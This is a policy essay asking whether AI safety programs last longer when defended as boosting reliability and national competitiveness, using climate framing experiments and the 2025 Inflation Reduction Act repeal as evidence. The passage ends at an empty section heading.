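# Framing AI safety as reliability and competitiveness: does it make safety programs last?

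## What the proposal is and how it is supposed to work

AI safety policy covers what governments do to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including testing powerful models, paying for research on how to control them, and preparing for accidents and misuse. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and hosted an international AI Safety Summit that November. The United States opened its own institute in 2024, inside the Commerce Department. One administration created the American institute without a statute, so the next could close it, cut its funding or give it other work without asking Congress.

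The next administration had other priorities. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and in June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The international mood had also shifted. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone pointed out that the summit series that began as a "Safety Summit" had become an "AI Action Summit" by its Paris meeting in early 2025. JD Vance, the US vice president, said at that meeting, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety."

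Some advocates and officials have responded by changing their argument for safety programs. They now argue that the programs make AI more reliable and the country more competitive. They hope that programs defended this way will outlast the government that set them up, because a government with no interest in AI catastrophes might still accept these reasons.

### Why dependable AI might be a competitive advantage

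In this debate, catastrophic risk is the chance that AI contributes to mass casualties, the collapse of critical systems or a lasting loss of human control. A dam above a town poses a similar problem on a small scale, because in almost any year nothing happens, but one failure would drown the town. Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system does what its users intend, including under unusual conditions. Competitiveness is the commercial or strategic position of a country or company relative to its rivals. For example, a garage is competitive if drivers cross town to use it because its repairs last.

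Reliability is supposed to make a country more competitive by increasing adoption. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) argue in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* that armed forces and businesses will hold back from using the most powerful models until they trust them to work controllably, so the country that understands its models best can deploy them most widely. There is some sign of this in the US government, where the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a 2026 brief from a think tank aligned with Trump, reports that some federal agencies have delayed or dropped projects with AI agents (systems that act on their own, for instance by running code or managing files) because they lack a clear security framework. Supporters' favourite precedent is aviation. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assuring Intelligence*, American crash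 investigators published their findings, and foreign airlines then adopted American safety standards because insurers and partners demanded it.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, makes the most careful version of the argument. Jackson argued that AI's net benefit is what counts in the long run, meaning its gains minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. To use made-up numbers, a country that gains 100 from AI and loses 40 to accidents ends up behind one that gains 80 and loses 10. Jackson called it "a missed opportunity" that the safety literature so seldom presents risk management as a source of advantage. But the argument rests mostly on frequent, mid-sized accidents, which cost from millions of dollars into the billions and which Jackson placed well below the threshold of a national catastrophe. A government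 could accept the whole argument and still do little about the rare disaster that safety programs exist to prevent.

### The chain from message to safety

For the strategy to succeed, four things have to happen in order:

1. A different message wins wider support for the program.
2. That support produces organised defenders, who will spend effort on the program's behalf.
3. The defenders secure law and money, so that closing the program becomes difficult.
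4. The program that survives still reduces the original risk.

The message step depends on framing, which means choosing which reason for a policy to put first without changing the policy. For example, a doctor who wants a patient to walk every day may talk about better sleep and not mention heart attacks. Defenders come from what political scientists call policy feedback, the process by which a policy creates supporters or opponents who then shape its future. For example, once a street has residents' parking permits, the permit holders object when the council proposes to scrap them.

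Defenders of a program try to codify it, which means writing into statute an office that so far rests on executive decision. People worried about catastrophe are no longer the only ones who want this. The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to authorise CAISI to protect its present mission "against political turnover", by which it means a future administration that might load the center with diversity initiatives.

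Durability means surviving a change of government, and a program may survive only in part. An AI safety program could keep its name but lose its funding, or keep its funding but spend it on something other than the original risk. Its name, funding, powers and work on the original risk therefore need to be checked separately.

The final step can fail in two ways even if the first three go well. Goal drift occurs when the purposes used to defend a program gradually replace its original purpose, as when a neighbourhood watch set up to prevent burglaries ends up mostly organising the street party. Capture occurs when a program comes to serve the industry it deals with at the expense of its public purpose. On a small scale, this happens when a food inspector lets restaurants write the inspection checklist.

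The strategy fails if any step fails. If the message changes no minds, there is nobody to organise. If people approve of the program but none of them would call a legislator about it, their approval will not stop a budget cut. If the program's defenders win supportive speeches but no statute, the next executive order could end it. If the program keeps its statute and budget but no longer works on catastrophic risk, it has survived for some other purpose. A program may also last because it is lucky or because few people notice it, but then the reframing did not save it.

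If each of the four steps has a 70 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, the chance that all four hold is about 24 per cent. Even at 90 per cent a step, it is only about 66 per cent. These figures are invented, and low odds would not by themselves be a reason to reject the strategy, since a program whose defenders argue openly from the danger may have worse odds. The steps also conflict, because concessions that bring in new supporters can use up the time and authority that the original work needs.

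### Changing the words, the work or the benefits

People who speak of "reframing" AI safety can mean any of three quite different things, and the risks differ with them.

A program can adopt the reliability framing by changing only its wording, and *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a 2025 memo from the Federation of American Scientists, comes close to this. It proposes a center whose name suggests product quality but whose work would plainly be about catastrophic risk. The center's tasks would include testing models for deception, power-seeking and use as weapons, warning the president of emergencies, and funding research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The memo adds that the research would encourage adoption and keep American industry competitive.

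A program can instead change what it does. The America First Policy Institute proposes that CAISI keep its tests for chemical, biological and cyber dangers and also become a "front door" where companies ask for government help, including with deregulation. CAISI would also report every quarter on competition with foreign powers and oppose foreign rules that hurt American firms. Companies would have good reason to defend such an office. But according to the institute, CAISI has only 20 to 30 full-time employees, too few for its missions, so each new service would compete with testing for staff.

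A program can instead keep its work and add real benefits for people who care little about the original risk. These are called co-benefits, meaning good effects of a risk-reducing policy other than the reduced risk. For example, someone who cycles to work to cut pollution also gets fitter. A security standard that stops attackers from hijacking AI agents could be a co-benefit of safety research, because a cautious agency could then use agents that it now avoids. A simple test of whether a co-benefit is real or just a slogan is whether anyone outside the safety community would miss it if the program closed.

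### What the advocates recommend

Where interest in AI safety is low, Whittlestone recommends policies that reduce the risk and also "genuinely" serve some other goal, and she warns against passing safety measures off as something they are not. Her examples of such policies are technologies that defend against AI-related dangers (such as AI-assisted vaccine development), government teams that track what new models can do, and preparation for crises such as attacks on critical infrastructure. A minister interested only in growth or national security could want any of these. She also says advocates should keep making the direct case for safety and have proposals ready for when an incident revives political interest.

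Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked on AI for the Trump administration, gave almost the opposite advice. In *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, an essay published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional after the November 2024 election, he argued that AI safety had lost Republican support by taking on too many goals at once. His main example was the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses CAISI. The framework asks developers to consider systemic bias and to consult environmental and advocacy groups, among many others. Ball wanted a narrow scientific program on major risks, with good technical staff and working partnerships with the leading companies, and he thought Republicans could be persuaded to back it. He described this as an opportunity and did not predict that it would happen.

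If Ball is right, advocates of co-benefits tend to overlook that a purpose that wins over one group can repel another. His later writing makes little use of reliability as a selling point. In *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren't Doing Nearly Enough* (2026), he and a co-author from the other party emphasized the danger itself, which they presented as an immediate threat to national security, and argued that both parties could agree on clear steps against it.

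*AI Policy Considerations for the Trump Administration*, which former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote with a co-author before Trump's second term began, starts from a conflict that the competitiveness message tends to hide. Companies in a hard race cut corners, and other people bear some of the risk they create, so the market will not supply enough safety on its own. The paper proposes a federal law that would replace a patchwork of state rules and clarify who is liable for harm, giving companies certainty and the public some protection. It also proposes prizes and purchase guarantees, modeled on the Covid vaccine program Operation Warp Speed, to speed up safety research. Brundage cared more about skilled people continuing to join the government than about whether Trump kept, rebranded or replaced the Safety Institute, which then had about ten research scientists.

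Janet Egan and Cole Salvador published *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* in Just Security in March 2025, amid reports that the administration planned to dismiss 500 NIST employees. They argued that a single AI disaster could turn the public against the technology, as happened with nuclear power, and let China move ahead. They noted that by 1984, five years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, nearly two-thirds of Americans opposed expanding nuclear energy. They also cited statistical work that associates the accident with a 72 per cent decline in reactor construction worldwide. They therefore recommended light oversight through expert staff in government, a central system for reporting incidents, and response plans agreed with industry in advance.

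This argument has an advantage over most appeals to competitiveness because it still mentions catastrophe, since the same disaster would hurt both the public and the industry. The nuclear figures need some caution, because American utilities were already ordering fewer reactors in the mid-1970s, as costs rose and demand grew more slowly. The argument also faces the difficulty Brundage identified. A backlash would hurt every AI company, while a company that rushes keeps the gains for itself, so a shared interest in avoiding disaster may not make any single firm careful.

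### Leicht's objection: the page is no longer blank

In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Anton Leicht, who writes on the politics of AI, doubts that new wording can do much at this stage. He argues that in 2023 politicians knew they understood little about AI, so advocates could present AI safety to conservatives as a matter of national security and to liberals as a way to rein in big technology companies. By February 2025, he says, this no longer worked because politicians had formed views and often thought they understood more than they did. Many associated AI safety with Biden-era regulation, and an aide could find out in one search which side an expert had taken over SB 1047, California's fiercely disputed AI safety bill of 2024.

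Leicht argues that renaming "AI safety" as "AI security" can signal a change of agenda, but only if the agenda has changed first, and advocates had said little about which of their 2023 demands they would give up. He imagines a head of "AI security" who goes to Congress with the same proposals he used to make as head of "AI safety". Someone will ask what the difference is, and "security sounds great to Republicans" won't satisfy them. Leicht allows that a measure can also pass with support from both parties because few people notice it. This works only while the measure needs little political capital, and he thinks many safety demands need more.

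In a second essay, *The Real Sycophancy Problem*, Leicht argues that obvious opportunism loses advocates the trust of the party they court and invites the other party to undo their gains if it wins the next election. The rhetoric they borrow can also serve ends they oppose. When the Trump administration scrapped Biden's rules on exporting advanced computing power, it used the language of winning the AI race, which AI policy groups had been repeating for months. Leicht still sees a natural fit on some issues, such as competition with China and the effect of AI on American workers, but none for extensive oversight of the leading AI companies, which many people worried about catastrophe would count among their top priorities.

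Leicht was reasoning from how lobbying works and did not test his claims, and one of his premises is now dated. He wrote that AI safety was nowhere among voters' priorities, but the introduction to ChinaTalk's 2026 interview with him, *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, describes AI as far more prominent politically than six months before. That prominence does not undo the opinions people have already formed, and may harden them further. His objection applies most to programs that change only their wording. It does little to undermine Whittlestone's approach, but if winning support requires changes of substance, those changes may take away from the work on catastrophic risk.

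### What climate policy can and cannot teach

For decades, advocates of climate policy have presented it as a way to create jobs, make energy cheaper, and improve health and security, and several changes of government have tested the results. AI policy has no comparable record. *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2026 article by Daniel Raimi for Resources for the Future, an environmental economics institute, compares the risks of AI and climate change. Both are global and uncertain, and either could cause irreversible damage. Raimi uses the economist Martin Weitzman's point that even an unlikely catastrophe can justify strong precautions. For instance, a 1 in 100 chance of losing $10 trillion has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $100 billion.

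AI safety and climate policy also face similar politics. Precautions impose immediate costs on firms that can identify them, while the benefit is spread across everyone and consists of harm that doesn't happen. Advocates naturally look for benefits that people can see. Both causes also divide the American parties, so their programs are at risk at each election. *Is Climate Change Ungovernable?* states that "policy is always reversible." The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Up in 2029*, a collection of essays from July 2026, makes durability an explicit aim of the next round of climate programs, after the mixed fate of the 2022 climate law.

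The visible benefits are harder for a safety program to match. Raimi describes a large solar project in Indiana that met strong opposition at first and now pays millions of dollars in property taxes and land leases, buys steel from local vendors and lets animals graze beside the panels. He urges the builders of AI data centers to learn from it. But data centers are part of the AI industry, not of a safety program. An office that tests models pays no property tax and employs a few dozen people, and residents of a town in Indiana would not see whatever good it does them.

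AI policy may also have less time than climate policy. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* covers 36 years of climate milestones, from the first World Climate Conference in 1979 through the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 to the Paris Agreement in 2015. The worst climate risks are decades or centuries away, as Raimi observes, whereas some AI experts expect catastrophic dangers within several years. A coalition that needs fifteen years to grow around a program could form too late.

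A small number of companies build the most capable AI models, whereas greenhouse gases come from power stations, vehicles and farms in every country. A government can therefore cover most of these models through a few agreements with their developers, but those same companies are likely to be the best-organised members of any coalition that defends the program.

Security agencies also have a direct interest in AI, which they have rarely had in climate policy. Frazier and Rozenshtein described reports in May 2026 of a planned executive order under which AI companies would share more information with government cybersecurity programs. They saw this as a sign that the White House had begun to take the cyber risks of new models seriously. An AI safety office might survive a change of government because intelligence and defence officials want its test results, whatever its supporters say about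 reliability or competitiveness. Its survival would then be poor evidence that the new framing had worked.

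## Whether co-benefit messages raise public support

Advocates of the reliability framing assume that a program gains support when people hear a different reason for it. Researchers have tested this idea on climate policy for more than a decade, usually by giving people short texts about jobs, health or cheaper energy and then asking for their views. The texts usually change those views little. In one test with more than 31,000 Americans, a message about co-benefits did no better than a video about tying knots.

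### How a framing experiment works

In a framing experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read texts that give different reasons for the same policy. A comparison group reads the usual reason or something unrelated, and then everyone answers the same questions. Suppose 52 per cent of people who read that a carbon tax limits warming support the tax, compared with 55 per cent of people who read that it creates jobs. The estimated effect of switching to the jobs text is then 3 percentage points.

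Because readers were assigned to texts at random, the groups should be similar in age, party and everything else, but chance can still produce a gap in support between them. If opinion on a yes-or-no question splits about evenly and n people read each text, chance alone will produce a gap larger than 1.96 × √(0.5/n) only 5 per cent of the time. Researchers usually treat a gap as real ("statistically significant") only if it exceeds that threshold. With 500 readers per text, the threshold is about 6 points, so a study would probably fail to detect a true gain of 3 points. This matters here because most of the effects are small.

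### Believing in a co-benefit and hearing about one

People who expect climate action to bring other benefits are more willing to act. Bain, Milfont and colleagues (2015), in *Co-benefits of addressing climate change can motivate action around the world*, found this pattern among 6,196 people in 24 countries, most of them university students. Participants imagined their country after it had acted on climate change and judged whether things such as the economy, pollution, and how caring people are would improve or worsen. They then reported how willing they were to take political action, such as voting for pro-environmental politicians, and to change habits at home. They also chose how much of a possible $150 prize they would give to an environmental organisation.

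People were more willing to act on climate change if they believed that action would bring economic and scientific progress or make society more caring and moral. Each of these beliefs was linked to willingness to act about as strongly as the belief that climate change is important. Expecting less pollution and disease had the weakest link, although advocates often cite those benefits. The pattern also held among 908 people who doubted that climate change was real, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to win over people who don't accept the original danger.

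But the participants did not read a persuasive message. People who already support climate policy may believe in its co-benefits because they support it, or a wider outlook may produce both the support and the belief. Bain and colleagues checked that political ideology, age and gender did not explain the pattern, but they acknowledged that establishing cause and effect would require further research.

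In two experiments for *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, Bernauer and McGrath (2016) randomly assigned a combined 1,664 Americans to texts that justified climate policy by lower climate risk, economic benefits, stronger communities or better health. They took some of the wording from an earlier experiment by Bain's group, which had reported gains that were strongest among climate sceptics. In the new experiments, the texts had no consistent effect on support for policy, intentions to change personal behaviour, or willingness to act as environmental citizens. Among people who did not think climate change was serious, some of the larger estimates suggested that the texts reduced support for policy, but these could be due to chance.

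The experiments were too small to rule out a modest gain. If 1,664 people were split evenly among four texts, about 416 would read each one, and on a yes-or-no question two groups would have to differ by roughly 7 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Bernauer and McGrath made their measures more precise by combining several questions into each, but they could still have missed a true effect of 2 or 3 points, and they acknowledged that they might have missed a real effect. Their results are mainly evidence against the idea that a new justification would transform public opinion.

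Bain's survey and these experiments can both be right, because a short text may fail to create belief in a co-benefit even if that belief makes people more willing to act. Research on health messages shows the same split between methods. *Communicating the health implications of global environmental change*, a 2026 review, found that people's intentions to campaign on climate rose after health messages in studies without random assignment, while randomised trials generally found no difference.

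By contrast, Beer (2025), in *Economic Arguments Build Wider Backing for Climate Action, 7-Country Poll Finds*, reported that stressing economic benefits can widen support without losing people who already worry about the climate. But unless a poll assigns its arguments at random, it mostly measures which arguments people like, and a voter who likes the argument about jobs may have supported the policy anyway.

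### Why people who know the argument move little

Bernauer and McGrath attribute their result to participants being "pre-treated", meaning that they had already met the arguments outside the experiment. Americans had heard years of claims and counter-claims about climate policy and jobs, and tended to choose news that suited their existing views, so one more paragraph on the subject would have little effect. Income, ideology and the opinions of friends also shape views on climate policy, and a text cannot change those.

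An experiment on a familiar argument measures only the effect of hearing it again. If the argument persuaded many people years earlier, they will support the policy whichever text they read, and the experiment may find no effect even though the argument is persuasive. Bernauer and McGrath expected larger effects among people who know little about an issue or hold weak opinions on it, so co-benefit messages could work better for a new subject such as AI safety than for climate change.

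They still advised governments to keep climate risk as the main justification. They argued that time, money and public attention are limited, so a campaign about other benefits could take resources away from the established case. This warning is sensible for a safety institute with a few dozen staff, but it assumes that the two messages compete. Bain and colleagues thought the messages should complement each other, though they also cited research suggesting that the two may cancel out when American conservatives hear them together.

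### Whether people believe the policy will deliver

Giving a different reason for a policy can raise support if people find that reason believable. Walker, Kurz and Russel (2018), in *Towards an understanding of when non-climate frames can generate public support*, gave 240 British students a made-up news article about strict measures to reduce car use, including congestion charges and higher fuel prices. Some articles mentioned only climate change or only public health. Others gave both reasons in the same words but in a different order. Support was higher when health was the only reason or came first. The effect was modest, and it was not reliably larger among climate sceptics.

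Their next experiment tested what they called a frame's relevance, meaning whether people believe the policy will help with the problem named. The researchers told 59 students about a lower speed limit and a higher fuel price, and presented both as measures either for the climate or for public health. The health reason for the speed limit, preventing injuries, is easier to believe than the one for the fuel price, reducing obesity. On a seven-point scale, support for the speed limit averaged 4.5 with the health reason and 3.8 with the climate reason. For the fuel price the order reversed, with 3.3 for health and 3.6 for climate. The reversal was statistically significant, but neither difference was significant on its own.

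The researchers then asked 80 people in a London park about a plan to double renewable energy. Some read that the plan would tackle climate change, and others that it would tackle rising energy prices, which worried most British households at the time. The prices text did not increase support, and its estimated effect was slightly negative. People found it less believable that the plan would help with prices, and those who doubted it were less supportive. People who expected to gain personally from the plan also supported it more, but reading about prices did not make them expect to gain, which matches the gap between Bain's survey and the experiments.

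All three samples are small, and the last two are very small, so the mechanism Walker and colleagues propose is plausible rather than established. If it is right, the competitiveness argument may be hard to make persuasive. Almost everyone would like their country to have a strong AI industry, but a listener may suspect that government testing slows companies down. To be persuaded, that listener has to accept both that testing increases trust and that trust leads to wider use. The claim that testing makes AI more dependable requires fewer steps of reasoning.

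### Two very large experiments in 2026

Small experiments leave doubt about small effects, but two studies published in January 2026 removed much of that doubt. In one, *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. A megastudy tests many messages at once on similar people with the same questions, so researchers can compare the messages fairly. In a registered report, the journal accepts the plan before the results exist, so it can't publish only the successes. Bernauer and McGrath had suspected that unpublished failures made earlier research on framing look better than it was.

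Six of the ten messages changed several attitudes, by between 1 and 4 percentage points. Republicans and Democrats responded about equally, although some theories predict that a message tailored to one group will work best on that group. No message raised donations to environmental causes. The ten strategies were chosen by how often researchers had cited them, and they cover much more than co-benefits. *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* (Reinhart and Pobis, 2026) reports that the message about scientific agreement did the most to persuade people that the world had warmed. The range of 1 to 4 points is therefore best read as a guide to what short climate messages of any kind can achieve.

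*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested a message explicitly labelled "co-benefits" and measured action as well as opinion. The study assigned 31,324 Americans to one of 17 messages or to the video about knots. Behavioural scientists submitted the messages through an open call, each using an approach they believed in, so the co-benefits message got a fair test. Participants assigned to it saw a social media feed about new jobs, economic growth, cleaner air and energy security, then wrote about a co-benefit they had experienced or could imagine.

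Everyone could then sign a petition, join a climate newsletter, write to their representative, or donate money that the researchers supplied. The table gives the percentage-point change in each action compared with the group that watched the video.

| Kind of action | Co-benefits message | Most effective message |
|---|---|---|
| Raising public awareness | +2 | +10 (acting together works and feels good) |
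| Political action | +1 | +6 (acting together works and feels good) |
| Giving or moving money | +1 | +6 (keeping American nature pure and sacred) |
| Changes in lifestyle | −1 | +6 (correcting beliefs about the costs of climate change) |

None of the estimates for co-benefits is statistically distinguishable from zero. A large gain is unlikely, since the plausible range for political action runs from about −1 to +3 points. The other column shows that some texts did move people, so the experiment could detect an effect. Goldwert and colleagues concluded that their results call into question the use of co-benefit messages to stimulate collective action.

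Letters to representatives come closest to the kind of defence a threatened program needs. About a third of the control group, who watched a video about knots, wrote a letter in favour of climate action. Goldwert and Vlasceanu's supplement to *A Megastudy of Behavioral Interventions* reports that the odds of writing one were 1.01 times as high among readers of the co-benefits message, practically no difference. A patriotic message that linked protecting the environment to protecting the American way of life raised the odds by about a quarter. An appeal to national pride may therefore prompt letters when an appeal to growth does not, although the patriotic text still asked people to act on climate change and did not replace the original reason for doing so.

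Co-benefit messages are meant to reach people unmoved by the usual argument, but neither Goldwert and Vlasceanu nor Voelkel found evidence that they work especially well on opponents. On raising public awareness, Goldwert and Vlasceanu found that the co-benefits message gained about 4 points among Democrats and had no detectable benefit among Republicans. They made many such comparisons, and this one barely passes the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it could be due to chance. Voelkel, by contrast, found that party made little difference, perhaps because Republicans find it easier to agree with a statement than to join a climate campaign.

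### Experiments on AI messages

Research on AI messages is much newer and has mostly compared one danger with another. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe did not draw attention away from present problems such as biased systems.

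The result weakens one reason for advocates to avoid mentioning catastrophic risks, because mentioning them does not appear to make people less concerned about immediate harms. But participants worried much more about immediate risks than existential ones, which gives advocates some reason to lead with immediate harms.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) recommended shifting from warnings of extinction to messages about everyday concerns. They argued that extinction warnings had failed to mobilise the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot picture themselves in the story. They tested messages on 1,063 people, and reported that concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work for advocacy organisations, so they have a stake in finding messages that work. Greater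 concern about jobs may also lead people to demand help with jobs without increasing support for an office that tests models for dangerous capabilities.

Neither study tested a message about reliability or competitiveness. The closest is an experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which people saw pairs of proposals for regulating AI and rated each one from 1 to 7. The researchers randomly varied whether the regulation was meant to protect people from AI harms or strengthen AI innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Randomising every feature at once lets researchers estimate how much each contributes to support.

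This design can show whether the public prefers regulation for safety or regulation for innovation. The reliability strategy depends instead on whether people will support the same safety program more when they hear that it helps the economy. A voter could prefer regulation for safety and still support a testing office more after learning that it also helps business. Innovation is also only one part of competitiveness, and the options do not include the fear of falling behind China.

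*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard in March 2026, before and after the event, and compared how far opinions shifted among people who knew the subject well and people who did not. Unlike the randomised experiments, it relied on people who had chosen to attend, and it had no similar audience at a different talk for comparison. It also dealt with the direct argument from danger, so it provides little evidence about reliability messages.

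Climate results may understate how much a new message could raise support for AI safety, because fewer people have heard the AI safety arguments many times. That advantage shrinks as AI becomes a larger political issue, and Leicht's objection that politicians have already made up their minds would apply to more and more of the public as well. But an experiment on people who have never thought about AI testing could overstate the message's effect, because in real politics an opponent soon replies.

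Researchers could test these messages directly by describing one program, such as a government office that tests powerful AI models, and randomly assigning people to read that it prevents catastrophes, makes AI dependable or keeps the country ahead. A comparison group would read no reason. Some people in each group would also read a reply, perhaps that testing slows American companies while their rivals catch up, because Bernauer and McGrath recommended testing messages against counter-messages. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 3-point gain on a question that splits opinion evenly, the study would need about 4,400 readers for each text, or more than 17,000 in all.

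### From one reading to a change of government

Most of these studies measured opinion minutes after people read a text, but a safety program may face its next hostile government years later. Goldwert and colleagues invited their participants back after two weeks and found no remaining differences between any message and the video about knots. Only about a quarter returned, too few to show whether the effects had faded or become hard to detect. Voelkel told Reinhart and Pobis that short messages "do not permanently fix the problem" and compared them to a session of physical therapy. His team plans field experiments to see what happens outside surveys.

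If people barely respond to a co-benefits message right after reading it, before anyone has contradicted it, a single exposure is unlikely to sway them years later, after they have heard many counterarguments. Repetition might have a larger effect, but none of these experiments imitated real campaigns, which repeat a message for years through politicians, employers and the news.

Surveys of the public also leave out the people who decide whether a program survives. A president or cabinet secretary who wants to close an office may never hear of a rise in public support from 60 to 63 per cent. Goldwert and colleagues cite research in which officials underestimated their constituents' support for clean energy, partly because interest groups and conservatives contact congressional offices more often. Much of the case for reliability and competitiveness is aimed at officials and legislators, who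 may respond quite differently from a survey panel. The weak results on the public make it less likely that a new message will build a mass constituency for AI safety, but they don't show whether it can persuade a few dozen people in government.

The experiments also only described benefits to people, whereas actual policies can provide them. A worker at a new battery factory could lose their wages if the program supporting the factory closes, so they may defend the program even if the argument about jobs never persuaded them.

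## Whether jobs and investment protected the US climate law of 2022

The Inflation Reduction Act, which Joe Biden signed in August 2022, was the largest attempt yet to protect climate policy by creating jobs and investment that people would not want to lose. It paid companies to build wind farms, solar farms and factories, and its designers expected the places that gained to defend it whichever party held power. No Republican in Congress voted for the law, but most of the money went to districts that Republicans represented. In July 2025 a Republican Congress repealed much of it, and almost every member from those districts voted for the repeal.

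### How the law's designers hoped to protect it

The law worked mainly through tax credits, which reduce a company's tax bill dollar for dollar. A company that spent $100 million on a solar farm, and paid its builders the going wage, could take $30 million off its taxes. If it built in an "energy community", a place whose economy had depended on coal, oil or gas, it could take off $40 million. A separate credit paid manufacturers for each battery, solar panel or turbine part they made. The more companies built, the more the government paid, and some estimates of the ten-year cost were as high as $1.2 trillion.

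The law's designers were relying on policy feedback to create defenders for it, as happened with Social Security. Retired people know that their monthly payment comes from the federal government, and politicians who threaten it tend to face a backlash. A tax credit could gain defenders among voters, who might vote against a representative who helped end it, or among companies, which might lobby to keep it.

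Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley (2026) explain in *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns* that voters must notice a new project and also link it to the politicians responsible. This is easier for companies, which have lobbyists to make the link for them, as Gazmararian pointed out in an interview for Heatmap's *A New Theory About Why Biden's Big Climate Law Failed*. His interviewer recalled that American chemical companies came to support the treaty protecting the ozone layer once they realised that they could sell replacements for the banned chemicals, and later backed stricter versions of it. But Patashnik and Zelizer, who study why some laws gain defenders and others do not, call the power of policies to remake politics "contingent, conditional, and contested".

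The Biden administration wanted much of the law's money to reach Republican areas in order to win Republican support. According to *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate?*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, 85 per cent of the investment and 68 per cent of the jobs were due to go to Republican districts. Other counts put the investment share nearer three-quarters.

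### What people expected to happen

Biden predicted in December 2024 that undoing these investments would be "politically costly and economically unsound", as the Washington Post's Toluse Olorunnipa recalled in *Biden's climate law boosted red states. Their lawmakers are now gutting it*. Jesse Jenkins, a Princeton professor and prominent advocate of the law, had already bet a bottle of Scotch that Congress would repeal none of its subsidies in 2025. He lost the bet when Congress repealed some of them, as his opponent later recounted for the Cato Institute.

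Mihan and Fankhauser (2025) made a more careful forecast in *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy subsidies?*, a University of Oxford brief. They scored House Republicans on the clean-energy investment in their districts, how closely contested their seats were, and their environmental voting records. They named 32 who might oppose a full-scale repeal, 14 of whom had already signed a letter defending the credits. Republicans had a majority of three at most, so a few defectors would be enough to block repeal.

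Mihan and Fankhauser expected the law to survive in an amended form, but warned that party leaders might force even those who had signed the letter to vote yes. Their data also gave reason to doubt the law would survive, because 23 of the 25 Republican districts with the most investment were safe seats, where representatives have more to fear from a rival in their own party than from a Democrat. Only 2 of those 25 representatives (8 per cent) had signed, compared with 6 per cent of all House Republicans, so a large investment in a district did little to predict whether its representative would sign.

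### From letters to votes

In August 2024, 18 House Republicans wrote to their party's leaders asking them not to repeal the law's tax credits. Andrew Garbarino of New York, who led the effort, said about another dozen would have signed "but for the politics" (E&E News, *Some House Republicans warn against climate law repeal*). In March 2025, 21 signed a new letter. "Don't just think you can repeal these things and have our support," Garbarino said, and Siegel and Bikales (2025) reported in *More Republicans sign on to protect IRA credits* that the signers might oppose the party's budget bill if it cut the credits.

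These Republicans had fully adopted the economic case for the law, which did not require them to care about the climate. The March letter described clean energy as necessary for Donald Trump's goal of making the country "energy dominant". pv magazine's *House Republicans warn electricity costs will rise under clean energy tax credit repeal* (2025) quotes a May letter in which twelve of them wrote about competitiveness and rising demand for electricity.

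Later that month, 14 signatories of the March letter repeated their support for the credits in a joint statement. The House then passed the budget bill 215 to 214, so one member switching from yes to no would have defeated it. According to Inside Climate News' *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA*, 13 of the 14 voted yes, and Garbarino missed the vote but had intended to support the bill. Buddy Carter of Georgia, whose district had seven projects and 4,462 promised jobs, explained his vote by citing other parts of the bill, including its tax and immigration measures, and Trump's victory in November.

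A rival group of 38 House Republicans had demanded full repeal, and the last round of bargaining made the energy provisions harsher to satisfy members who wanted deeper cuts. Only 10 of the 38 represented districts with projects that the law supported. One of them, Ralph Norman of South Carolina, had six projects in his district with commitments for 1,933 jobs, but said he simply disliked subsidies.

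The Senate passed its version on 1 July only because Vice President JD Vance broke a tie (Ballotpedia, *One Big Beautiful Bill Act*). Thom Tillis of North Carolina, one of three Republican senators who voted no, had raised concerns about energy projects in his state and cuts to Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes. Trump attacked him publicly, and Tillis announced he would not run again.

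Two days later the House approved the bill by 218 to 214. Only two Republicans voted against it, Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania (Washington Examiner, *House hands Trump his July 4 victory*). Fitzpatrick was therefore the only one on Mihan and Fankhauser's list of 32 to vote no. They had included him because of his environmental voting record, and had counted no clean-energy investment in his district. Olorunnipa reported that Republicans represented 17 of the 20 districts due to gain most from the manufacturing credit, and all 17 had voted for the bill.

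The repeal was large but partial. Muresianu, an analyst at the Tax Foundation, estimated in *How the One Big Beautiful Bill Changes Green Energy Tax Credits* that it would save the government $484.5 billion over ten years, roughly half of what the credits would have cost. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, noted that Congress also took back substantial funding for grants and loans.

The law's defenders seem to have softened some of the terms. House leaders protected credits for biofuels before the first vote, and senators removed a proposed tax on wind and solar projects hours before the Senate vote. The House wanted to require new projects to start construction within 60 days to keep their credits, but the final law gave wind and solar projects a year. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposes the subsidies, saw these changes as proof of how entrenched the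 subsidies had become. Republican members could bargain over the details in private, but very few would vote against the whole bill.

### Whether voters rewarded the investment

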